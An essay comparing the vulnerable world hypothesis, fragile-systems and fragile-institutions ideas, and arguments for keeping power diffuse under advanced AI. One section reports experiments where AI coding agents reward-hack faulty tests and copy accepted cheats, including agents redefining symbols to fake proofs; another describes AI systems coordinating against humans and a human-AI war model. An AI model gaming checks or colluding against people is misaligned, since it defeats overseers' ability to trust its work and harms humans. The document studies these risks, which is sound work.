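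Type 0 is based on two real calculations about nuclear weapons, one of which was wrong. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it would not. Before an American nuclear test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, but the yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. If the 1942 calculation had been the wrong one, a nuclear explosion could have ignited the atmosphere.

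### Why the remedies concentrate power

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective policing, and strong global governance. He thinks the first two have limited promise. Halting all invention would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. Delaying particular technologies can gain time, but does not help if destruction remains easier than protection in the long run.

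Changing people's motives would reduce Type 1 risk surprisingly little. Bostrom finds it plausible that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose that 10,000 people are willing to attack, and that the number needed to devastate civilisation is between 1 and 10,000, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Devastation is then certain. If only 5,000 people are willing to attack, the probability of devastation is still log₁₀(5,000) / log₁₀(10,000), or 92.5 per cent.

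This leaves policing and global governance. To stop every potential attacker, a state would have to notice anybody who began to prepare an attack. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones around the neck. Algorithms examine the recordings and send anything suspicious to human officers, who can dispatch a drone or the police. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, which is less than 1 per cent of world output. This is far cheaper than giving everybody an AI guard as clever as a human, since the software only has to pick out cases for people to review.

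Policing within countries is not enough if one country refuses to do it. When a single attacker can kill billions, a state that rejects surveillance out of respect for privacy endangers everybody else. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates. Domestic policing also can't fix a Type 2a vulnerability, because there the states themselves are the danger. A global institution could forbid states to use the technology, inspect them, and perhaps keep nuclear weapons of its own in case one of them broke the rules. A superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would be close to a singleton, and Bostrom notes that, for his hypothesis, it would work as well as a global institution.

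Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build any of this after a black ball appeared. The superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament, while a dangerous biological discovery might leave hours or days to react. He therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to activate it. One safeguard would be to require permission from several independent parties before the system could operate.

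Bostrom does not conclude that the world should adopt these measures. He sets aside most of the arguments against them, but repeats his warning that a bad world government might be impossible to replace. His low threshold for devastation strengthens this worry. Losing 15 per cent of its population would be horrifying, but humanity would probably recover. It might never recover from a world government that locked in bad values. The case for these measures is therefore much stronger if black balls would end civilisation for good, or devastate it repeatedly, than if they would devastate it only once.

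### Manheim's fragile systems

Manheim (2018) argued in a draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, that Bostrom's urn of inventions could be dangerous even if it held no black balls. He developed the draft into *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, published in *Futures* in 2020. In it, he proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, society's systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain to come. Each invention might be useful and harmless by itself, but the accumulation of white and grey balls creates the danger. Manheim adds this accumulation to Bostrom's list as a fifth kind of vulnerable world.

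A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals. If a horse died, the family could borrow one from a neighbour. A modern farm may rely on satellite navigation, specialised microchips and remote servers that calculate how much water each field needs. When the servers fail, all the neighbours lose the service too, so they cannot help as they could with a horse.

Manheim starts with a simple formula. If a system needs every one of its *N* parts, and part *i* fails independently with probability *Fᵢ*, the chance that the system fails is

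1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ).

Suppose a system fails if any one of its parts fails, and each part independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing. A system with three parts then has about a 3 per cent chance of failing, and a system with a hundred parts has a 63 per cent chance. If each of the hundred parts has an independent backup that is equally reliable, the system's chance of failing drops to about 1 per cent.

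But backups often share a weakness. Car makers had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. Research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms found that 12 to 13 per cent of their direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers one step further back.

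Growing fragility does not have to end in collapse. According to Manheim, that requires three further conditions:

- **No way back.** People cannot return to simpler systems, perhaps because they have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who understood it have gone.
- **Rare failures.** Serious failures come so seldom that people build systems far too complex to maintain or replace before one occurs.
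- **Failures that spread.** A failure in one system causes failures in others, or many systems depend on the same thing.

Having few small failures can be dangerous, because small failures make people look for weaknesses and pay to fix them. A company that prevents most small failures loses these warnings and may keep adding complexity until a very large failure occurs. In a draft, Manheim calls this a "complexity overhang".

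Companies also have too little reason to prevent the worst failures, because they can lose no more than they own. Suppose a firm worth $100 million has a 1 per cent chance of a failure that would bankrupt it and cost everyone else $10 billion. Eliminating the risk is worth about $1 million to the firm's owners and $101 million to society, so the firm will sensibly refuse to spend $5 million to remove it.

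Manheim also lists assumptions on which his hypothesis depends. At least one critical system, such as agriculture, must keep becoming more efficient in ways that make it less resilient. Society must not become so rich that it can easily afford backups for everything. Hidden weaknesses must remain hard to find. AGI might undermine the last two assumptions by creating great wealth and searching systems for flaws, although people would still have to spend the wealth on backups and fix the flaws.

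A natural objection is that some self-sufficient group would survive even if the world's food supply collapsed. Manheim replies in the draft that the collapse would probably be gradual, giving other people time to find such groups and fight over their supplies. This makes survival harder, but it seems a weak reason to expect extinction, since hungry people without fuel or working ports would struggle to reach every remote island. The EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* describes a more modest view, that collapse is not inevitable but might be as worrying as extinction. Rebuilding would be very difficult, and the new civilisation might also collapse or have much less benign values than ours.

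Manheim agrees with Bostrom that restricting technology and effective global governance could help. But he expects no benefit from policing or from changing people's motives, because systems can become fragile without anyone wishing to cause harm. For example, freedom tags would have recorded nothing suspicious at the pigment factory. He would rather have research funders consider how each technology might fail and invest in technologies that make society more resilient.

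The two names are easy to mix up. Manheim himself refers once to Bostrom's "fragile world scenarios", in both the draft and the final paper, although Bostrom's term is "vulnerable".

### How a small shock becomes a catastrophe

The two hypotheses can also be combined, with an invention or an accident starting a disaster and fragile systems making it worse. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, analyse catastrophes that might kill a tenth of humanity or more. They distinguish four elements:

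- A **hazard** is the event or process that starts the trouble, such as an asteroid or a new virus.
- **Vulnerability** is the property of a system that determines how large a catastrophe the hazard leads to.
- **Amplification** is the process by which the damage grows beyond the direct impact.
- **Latent risk** lies dormant until conditions change.

In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* got stuck in the Suez Canal. The direct impact was one blocked waterway, but so much trade depended on the canal that the losses ran to billions of dollars. Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate latent risk with a scheme to cool the planet by adding particles to the upper atmosphere. The scheme might work well for decades, but if a war stopped it, the planet would warm very quickly.

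They think that vulnerability has been growing as the world becomes more connected, less diverse and more reliant on technology that nobody fully understands. Connections make small shocks less harmful and large ones worse. They borrow the image of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if any fall, they all will. Food trade similarly lets a country survive a bad harvest, but the world now gets much of its food from a few staple grains and a few exporting countries.

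Arnscheidt and colleagues want governments to do more about these dangers, but they warn that top-down control is not necessarily better. Any system for governing a complex world becomes part of its complexity and might make things worse. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's remedies. If every country relied on one surveillance network to stop attackers, a single software fault could leave them all unprotected at once. Arnscheidt and colleagues prefer flexible institutions, backups for critical infrastructure, and a variety of possible responses to a shock.

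### Fragile institutions

Some of the best features of the present world depend on conditions that nobody created to support them. Power is spread over many centres, people can argue openly, and societies can correct some of their mistakes. These things are possible partly because rulers need other people's work, taxes and obedience. If advanced AI could supply all the work and obedience, rulers might have much less reason to tolerate opposition.

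A wide river may protect a town from invaders although nobody put it there as a defence. Merchants who build a bridge to trade may not notice that they have made the town easier to attack. Similarly, a government that replaced its soldiers with loyal machines to save lives would also remove people who might have refused to fire on a crowd.

Several writers describe parts of this idea. A comment on the LessWrong essay *varieties of doom* suggests that humanism arose because ordinary people became economically and militarily valuable, and that full automation is reversing those incentives. The online book *liberty by design* predicts that we will lose the "implicit guardrails that currently keep democracy safe" and aims to replace them with explicit checks and balances. *resilience via fragmented power* says that a resilient civilisation must not concentrate power too much, and that misaligned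 or misused AI becomes a problem only when it can exercise substantial power.

No standard source seems to call this idea a "fragile world", and neither Bostrom nor Manheim uses the phrase this way. The idea also differs from value fragility, since institutions could be fragile even if values were not.

If the idea is right, keeping AI under control is not enough to make it safe, because perfectly obedient AI could still destroy these institutions. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, reaches a similar conclusion, mainly because he is concerned about black balls. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that artificial superintelligence would give people enormous destructive power whether or not it stayed under human control. Nielsen also thinks much alignment work brings this closer by making powerful AI easier to sell. He would ask whether a given safety project makes AI companies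 more central and powerful, or builds the capacity to govern and defend "more broadly across society".

The idea is much vaguer than the other two because it sets no threshold for damage and doesn't specify which features of the present deserve protection. Factory farming, for example, is also a feature of the present world that might end if power shifted. Anyone who wants to preserve existing institutions has to explain why they are valuable and how to protect them without also protecting the injustices they permit.

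### Three test cases

The differences are clearest when all three ideas are applied to the same events.

| Event | Vulnerable world | Fragile systems | Fragile institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Yes, if it is easy enough to cause | Yes, if disruption spreads and society cannot recover | Only through the response |
| Cascading grid failure | Only loosely | Yes, if nobody can restart the grid | Only through the response |
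| Bloodless AI-backed takeover | Not at the usual threshold | No | Yes |

Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a pandemic virus that combines the worst traits of several diseases. One such cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Police found that it had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but its attacks killed dozens. AI could supply the competence that such groups have lacked, which would create a Type 1 vulnerability.

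The death toll would also depend on the systems the virus passed through. Air travel grew from two billion passengers a year in 2000 to four billion in 2019, so an infection can now cross the world faster. If too many workers fell ill, power and food supplies might fail. Governments might respond with emergency surveillance and rule by decree, and keep both after the pandemic ended. Institutions could suffer lasting damage even if the virus killed few people.

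Suppose a software fault shuts down one power station, its neighbours become overloaded, and a whole continent loses electricity. Water pumps, card payments and phone networks soon stop. This is not a typical black ball, because nobody has attacked anything or invented a new weapon. It would resemble Type 2b if it happened because hundreds of companies had each saved money by neglecting backups.

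If engineers restored power within days, the outage would be an expensive disaster but not a collapse. In the worst case, restarting the grid requires things that need the grid to work. Manheim describes a similar problem in computer networks, where two pieces of software each need the other to start. Engineers can then send out an older version only over the broken network, unless they can mail copies through a postal service that doesn't depend on it.

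In one hypothetical case, a small group uses AI to take control of the government, army and police in every major country. Nobody dies, the power stays on and the economy grows. Of the three ideas, only the one about fragile institutions directly counts this takeover as damage, because nobody can now remove the rulers or safely contradict them. It isn't devastation in Bostrom's usual sense, which requires 15 per cent of the population to die or output to halve. It isn't a collapse in Manheim's sense either, and the new rulers might even make the grid more reliable and prevent pandemics.

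However, Bostrom also mentions a stricter version of his hypothesis, in which the disaster has to be an existential catastrophe. This includes "the permanent blighting of our future potential", so a bloodless takeover could qualify if it locked in bad values. The two ideas would still differ on a takeover by rulers who governed well, or who lost power after 50 years. Someone who values the institutions themselves would regard either as a serious loss.

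### The Friendly World Hypothesis

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) describes a rough converse of Bostrom's view, which he calls the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. Nielsen says he implicitly believed this for most of his life and that many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious. If the hypothesis is true, the main argument for worldwide surveillance fails.

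Both hypotheses could be true, so they are not exact opposites. A future technology might be certain to kill a fifth of humanity but unable to end civilisation. The world would then be vulnerable by Bostrom's usual standard and friendly by Nielsen's. Nielsen regards the two views as ends of a continuum.

One argument for a friendly world is that if destroying everything were easy, it would already have happened by accident. Nielsen replies that accidents produce very few of the possible arrangements of matter, while people who understand physics or biology can search directly for the dangerous ones. He also describes a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they learned enough chemistry to make oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could set the planet alight, because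 burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. He has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a vulnerable world could seem safe until its inhabitants understood it.

Nielsen now takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously, though he is not sure it is true. He doubts that open, aggressive research in basic science should continue forever, and he wonders what could replace it without giving up the benefits of a liberal society.

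### The record of resilience

Another objection is that people have always dealt with new dangers as they arose. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Nielsen calls this the best sceptical response and expects the strategy to keep working well in the short term.

He replies that it works only if dangers grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Experts can also fail to see a sudden change coming. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke "as an expert in explosives".

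Past survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Two rival powers have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war for the 77 years to 2026 would have been 46 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would have been about 2 per cent. Surviving this long is therefore good evidence against a yearly risk as high as 5 per cent, but it would not be surprising if the risk were 1 per cent. A yearly risk of 1 per cent would still make war more likely than not over the next 77 years.

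Manheim accepts that modern computer networks are not fragile, even though their parts often fail, because their designers planned for those failures. But he thinks that systems built to withstand expected faults remain exposed to unexpected ones. Ecosystems are more robust in this respect, because several species can often fill the same role in different ways, whereas an engineer's backup is usually a copy of the original.

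### Whether anyone could test these ideas

The vulnerable world hypothesis is about every technology that people might ever invent. Nielsen points out that this makes it impossible to test in the usual way. A thousand harmless inventions would not refute it, because the next might be a black ball. Inventing a cheap device that killed everyone would refute the Friendly World Hypothesis, but it would not prove that the disaster had been almost inevitable. Whether a technology is ruinous also depends on what else exists. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building regulations.

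Nielsen answers that evidence can still make the hypothesis more or less plausible. Nuclear weapons and pandemics were hard to foresee without the relevant science, which is a reason to suspect that other dangers remain undiscovered. Bostrom says the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as his hypothesis is probable. But reasonable people could put that probability at 5 per cent or 80 per cent, and no experiment will settle the question before they have to decide what to build.

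Manheim's hypothesis has a similar problem. It describes what happens if technological development continues indefinitely, so a century without a collapse would not refute it. But researchers can check its assumptions and conditions separately. They can measure how many companies rely on the same supplier, test whether a hospital could work from paper records, and observe whether failures are becoming rarer and larger.

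Historians can also test parts of the idea about institutions by examining how often soldiers' refusal to obey has brought down a dictator, and whether rulers who do not need their citizens' taxes treat them worse. Such studies could show how much present freedoms depend on the need for human cooperation, but not whether laws, habits or new institutions would preserve those freedoms once that need was gone, because no society has yet been in that position.

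## The argument for keeping power spread out

If present freedoms depend partly on rulers' need for other people, AI could endanger those freedoms even when every system works as intended. Some writers conclude that AI safety should include protecting the spread of power itself. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Irreversible harm needs concentrated power, because somebody has to be able to impose an outcome on everyone else.
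2. When many independent centres hold power, they can block one another's worst plans and correct one another's mistakes.
3. Advanced AI weakens this protection by replacing the people whose cooperation rulers need.
4. Safety work should therefore protect the spread of power directly, as well as making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

The argument aims at diffuse power, which means that no person, group or AI system can impose its will on everyone else.

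### How good the premises are

An EA Forum essay on fragmented power defends the first premise by treating nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI as versions of one danger, in which a few people hold enormous destructive power. The premise is true of takeovers almost by definition, but it fails for some other disasters. Nobody imposed farming on the world, and billions of people could cause a climate catastrophe by each burning a little fuel. Calling power "concentrated" is also confusing in the case of engineered diseases. If anybody could make a virus that killed billions, the problem would be that millions of people had that power. The essay counts this power as concentrated because each person would hold so much of it. That definition makes the premise fit engineered diseases, but it also makes "spread power out" ambiguous advice, because letting many people decide together how to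 use a dangerous capability is very different from giving it to each of them.

The essay supports the second premise with examples from biology and economics. A body survives the death of any one cell, and its immune system attacks cells that multiply at the expense of the rest. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, shops still had food because many people adapted independently.

But independent centres have to act together to stop a would-be ruler, and divisions among them can make this harder. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* mentions the Spanish conquistadors, who exploited conflicts among the peoples of the Americas, and the Persian Empire, which sponsored conflicts among the Greeks. Suppose one of ten powers tries to seize control, and at least six of the other nine must resist to stop it. If each independently has an 80 per cent chance of resisting,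 the resistance succeeds 91 per cent of the time. If bribes and threats cut that chance to 50 per cent, it succeeds only 25 per cent of the time. The second premise therefore depends on centres being hard to bribe or threaten one at a time, which probably requires alliances or shared laws.

The evidence for the third premise comes mostly from the history of states. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their people partly because they need their taxes, labour and military service. A government that needs skilled workers, for example, has a reason to build schools. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

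"Rentier" states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that such a state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, while citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. AI could have a similar effect anywhere if most tax revenue came from the profits of automated firms. Oil revenue does not always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and still is, so good institutions can apparently survive a change in who funds them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its army, courts and hospitals, and advanced AI could remove that need too.

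### Civilisation as a superintelligence

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the present arrangement is worth protecting. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, think it is, because civilisation as a whole is already a superintelligence that serves human interests. They count people and their institutions, as well as machines, as parts of this superintelligence. They borrow a thought experiment from an earlier work by Miller and Eric Drexler, in which somebody passes problems and rewards through a window into a sealed box. A box of algae and fish can do little except convert light into chemical energy. A box with a person inside can solve many more problems, and a box containing an industrial civilisation can solve vastly more.

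Researchers often imagine that a superintelligent machine would have a utility function, a rule it uses to score how desirable every outcome is. Civilisation has no such rule, but Peterson and colleagues say it has a "tropism", a tendency to grow in certain directions, as a plant grows towards light. People make a voluntary exchange only if they all expect to gain. If the exchange harms nobody else, economists call it a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Civilisation tends, imperfectly, towards such improvements, so human preferences already shape it.

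Peterson and colleagues would strengthen this process rather than design a machine to replace it. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they say that political philosophy advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and started asking whether there had to be a single ruler. They think that trying to give one all-powerful AI the right goals repeats the old mistake. At best it would produce a benevolent dictator, and somebody would have to settle what humans really want before the technology arrives, a question philosophers have debated for thousands of years.

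Peterson and colleagues would prefer many parties to deploy the first AGI technology simultaneously, so that the systems serve many different ends and none can dominate. They argue that if people can control a breakthrough system well enough to choose its ultimate goal, they can also prevent it from taking over. That may be true, but a developer with that much control might prefer to keep the system for itself. Peterson and colleagues also agree with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff is more likely than a slow one, which would leave little time for sharing. Their plan also depends on secure computers. AI systems are good at finding flaws in software, and rules for their behaviour would do little good if they could hack the machines enforcing them.

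It is encouraging that companies and states, which are far more capable than any individual, have mostly managed to coexist with individuals and with one another. But they are all made of people, so a company that set out to poison a city would have to find employees willing to do it, whereas a company staffed by obedient AI would not.

*Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) extends the idea of voluntary cooperation to artificial minds whose goals may be very alien to humans. Such cooperation doesn't require shared values, because each participant can refuse a bad deal. One reader replied that voluntary interaction has been great for humans but not for orangutans, who contribute nothing to human society and get little from it. The reader added that humans might be in the same position once AI does everything better.

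Peterson and colleagues partly anticipate this worry. They report increasing concern that human skills will lose nearly all their economic value, and they suggest gradually giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. People would then own something valuable even if nobody wanted to hire them. But those rights would protect them only while far more powerful AI systems respected human property.

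### What keeps the peace

Voluntary exchange also requires peace. Goldstein, who also co-wrote the draft on the polarity problem, argues that peace among humans depends on "a fragile web of institutions" that may not extend to AI. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* starts from a standard model of war as failed bargaining. Suppose two countries dispute some territory, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. War is then worth 40 per cent of the original value to each side (0.5 × 0.8). An equal division gives each side 50 per cent, so both should prefer it.

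Such bargains depend on conditions that people usually take for granted. Both sides need a similar idea of who would win a war, which countries get from earlier wars and from what they know of each other's forces. No one has any experience of a war between humans and AI systems, and an AI's test scores are weak evidence of its chance of winning one. The two sides also need focal points, which are obvious limits that each expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. These limits work best when they apply to both sides. If AI had no civilians, for example, the two sides could not agree to spare each other's.

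Bargains also depend on a fairly stable balance of power. Suppose that humans have a 90 per cent chance of defeating a group of AI systems this year but only a 10 per cent chance next year. Whoever wins a war this year gets the disputed resources in both years, but fighting destroys a fifth of them. If humans attack now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent of a year's resources, in each year, for a total of 1.44. If humans wait, the AI systems can expect 0.72 from a war next year, so the systems will concede no more than 0.28. Even if humans got everything this year, their total would be only 1.28. Humans would therefore attack, although both sides would do better with an agreement that each could trust the other to keep.

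Goldstein's paper is about conflict between humans and AI and does not recommend spreading power for its own sake. But it supports the broader argument by showing that peace may depend on conditions that AI developers have no particular reason to know about or preserve. The calculation also applies to two human governments if AI is about to make one much stronger than the other.

### Ten actors with the same power

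Whether spreading power makes people safer depends on how many of its holders have to take part in a misuse. Suppose a single holder has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to misuse some power. If ten such actors hold it instead, with independent chances, and any one of them can act alone, the chance that somebody misuses it is 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If six of the ten have to agree, the chance is about 2 in 10 billion (almost exactly 210 × 0.01⁶ × 0.99⁴, where 210 is the number of ways to choose six actors out of ten).

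Requiring even two of the ten to agree reduces the risk to 0.43 per cent, less than half the risk from a single holder.

One per cent may also be too low an estimate of the risk from a single holder, because power can attract people who are more likely to misuse it. Power also tends to outlast the people who first gather it. *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* notes that most leaders of the French Revolution were dead within a decade, executed by the political machine they had created, and that Napoleon then took power and waged war across Europe. If ten people hold an office one after another, and each has a 1 per cent chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one of them does so is again 9.6 per cent.

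Spreading power helps prevent acts that need wide cooperation, such as taking over a country, but raises the risk of acts that one actor can carry out alone, such as releasing an engineered virus. The vulnerable world hypothesis is worrying largely because of acts that need only one person. Technology can also move an act from one category to the other, as when machines replace soldiers who could have refused to fire on a crowd.

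Someone who wants power spread out has no reason to want everyone to own a machine that can make deadly viruses. A better policy would be to have few such machines and to require several independent people to approve their use. Similarly, ten governments could share one superintelligence instead of each having its own, if they could make sure that it took major actions only when six of them agreed.

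### When the actors fail together

These calculations assume that the actors' risks are independent. Suppose all ten actors take advice from the same AI model, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that leads them all to misuse their power together. The table adds this fault to their separate risks.

| Who has to take part | Risk if actors are independent | Risk with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
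| Any 1 of 10 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| Any 2 of 10 | 0.43% | 0.53% |
| Any 3 of 10 | 0.011% | 0.11% |
| Any 6 of 10 | 0.00000002% | 0.10% |
| A single holder | 1% | 1.1% |

The fault makes little difference when one actor can do the harm alone. When six have to agree, it makes misuse about five million times as likely, although the risk is still only about a tenth of that from a single holder. If the ten actors always behaved identically, every risk in the independent column would become 1 per cent, because they would in effect be one actor.

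AI systems can also fail together by copying one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. Under the instructions, agents could not write code specially to pass the test, and had to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass anyway, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for that one input.

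When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Others worked in teams and could read their teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic check had labelled this code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats cheated too.

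Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent to cheat in every round and 64 to be honest. Among the other agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. On one problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings.

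The comparison between neighbours is not clean evidence of copying. If a problem is easy to cheat on, its agents will have more cheating neighbours and will also be more likely to cheat even without copying. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid's experiments are more convincing, because planting one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for the main model and from 9 to 86 per cent for an older one, GPT-4.1.

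All the agents in the networks ran the same model, and other models behaved differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran the coding agent Claude Code on it 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat, but never removed it either. A mixture of models might therefore slow the spread of bad behaviour without correcting it.

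Agents that want to correct others also need a way to do so. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that learned to redefine the symbols in a mathematical conjecture so that it became trivially true. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents found the trick. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Vaid says that some agents reported the cheating but lacked the tools to stop it.

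The behaviour of these groups doesn't show that one corrupt official will corrupt a whole country, because human societies differ from them in important ways. Vaid's agents had one kind of task, no conflicting interests, and no courts or elections. Rival governments have much more reason than those agents to expose one another's misconduct. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also says it is not yet clear how strongly bad behaviour spreads outside experiments, since the agents that picked it up in one recent incident may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

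The results are more relevant to a society that has handed much of its work to AI. If ten ministries all use copies of one model and read the same files, a single accepted abuse could become normal in all of them, so they might not act as ten separate checks on a president. An objection might also do more good before an abuse has official approval than afterwards. In Vaid's experiments, after an honest agent posted a warning, 20 per cent of agents went on to cheat if the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did so if the record already labelled it accepted.

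### Races between rivals

Having several powers may make each of them less careful. Suppose a careful AI developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a developer in a hurry has a 5 per cent chance. Five independent developers in a hurry would together create a risk of about 23 per cent. Even if all five agreed to be careful, the risk would be about 5 per cent.

Peterson and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with advanced nanotechnology, which could allow precise and powerful weapons. Each side might attack first because it feared the other would, even if neither wanted war. Peterson and colleagues would like all parties to deploy a shared defence system at the same moment, but one of them might finish early and attack instead. They see "no simple answer" to this.

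One reply is that the race is dangerous partly because the prize is so large. A government that expects the winner to rule the world forever has a strong reason to cut corners or even start a war. It has much less reason if the winner will only sell better software for a few months. Keeping power spread out could therefore make a race less dangerous. This reply is weaker for companies, which might race for profit even if nobody could take over the world.

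Having one developer would not guarantee caution either, since a monopoly could hide its mistakes and would have no competitor to point them out. The better response is to decide separately how many developers there are and how many people control them. Several governments could jointly supervise one laboratory, which would end the race between laboratories without giving any single government control. The governments would still have to agree on who ran the laboratory and stop anyone from building another in secret.

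### AI powers that cooperate against humans

Rivals can restrain one another and still agree to exploit someone weaker. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers that distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, with no African representatives present. Several AI powers might likewise divide up resources that humans need.

Goldstein describes how AI systems could learn to act together. They might begin by going on strike at companies that use AI workers, then pool money for research that benefits them all. Later they could vote on common policies, set up their own police and collect taxes from one another. They could also act together without a government, as rebels in a civil war do.

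Goldstein suggests making such cooperation harder by building AI systems with many different designs. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which twenty people could overpower a man with only six bullets, but only if they coordinate. AI systems that think in very different ways might also struggle to coordinate. Goldstein would also give AI systems some legal rights within existing countries, so that they identify with those countries rather than with one another. He would let them own property and trade with humans, so that they have more to lose from a war.

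These suggestions partly conflict. Goldstein also wants AI systems to resemble humans, so that the two sides can predict each other and agree on limits to war. But systems that all resembled humans would also resemble one another, and might coordinate more easily. Rights and property would make peace more attractive to AI systems, but would give them more resources if they later turned against humans. Using different designs seems a useful precaution, since it also makes shared faults less likely, but systems much cleverer than humans might well find ways to cooperate despite their differences.

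### Losing influence without a takeover

Power could remain spread over many institutions while people lost control of all of them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "gradual disempowerment". It could happen without a coup, a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a plan by AI systems to seize control.

Kulveit and colleagues first explain why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on human work, so they have to satisfy people. In the figures the paper cites, American consumers account for about 70 per cent of their country's spending, and about 60 per cent of its output goes to pay for labour. Companies supply good coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work.

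Competition could undo this through a series of individually sensible decisions. A firm that replaces its managers with faster and cheaper AI takes customers from firms that do not. A government that automates its army gains an advantage over its neighbours. People then earn less and pay less tax, so firms and governments have less reason to care what they want. AI can also write the news and entertainment and become the friend or adviser people trust most, which would give people less influence over their own culture.

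The process might be hard to notice because people could keep getting richer. Suppose that 95 per cent of an economy serves human wants and grows by 3 per cent a year. The other 5 per cent consists of AI systems building things for one another, and it grows by 30 per cent a year. After 20 years, people have about 80 per cent more than they started with, but their share of the economy has fallen to 15 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss "relative disempowerment". In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can no longer afford necessities.

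In this scenario, there could be a hundred competing companies and two hundred independent states, none able to impose its will on the others. Power would be diffuse, but people would have very little of it. Spreading power among institutions therefore doesn't ensure that people control it, and an argument for diffuse power that ignores this could protect institutions from one another without protecting people from them.

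Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions may not reliably correct one another. A government can regulate a harmful industry, but the industry can also influence the government. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. Moreover, competition would put companies, states and cultural institutions under the same pressure to replace people, and this shared fault might cause them all to fail people together.

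*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed many human workers, the incentives to treat people well might survive. People would also start with votes, savings and legal rights, which they could use to slow the process while these still had an effect. The scenarios are most worrying if change is too fast for politics to keep up with but never sudden enough to cause alarm.

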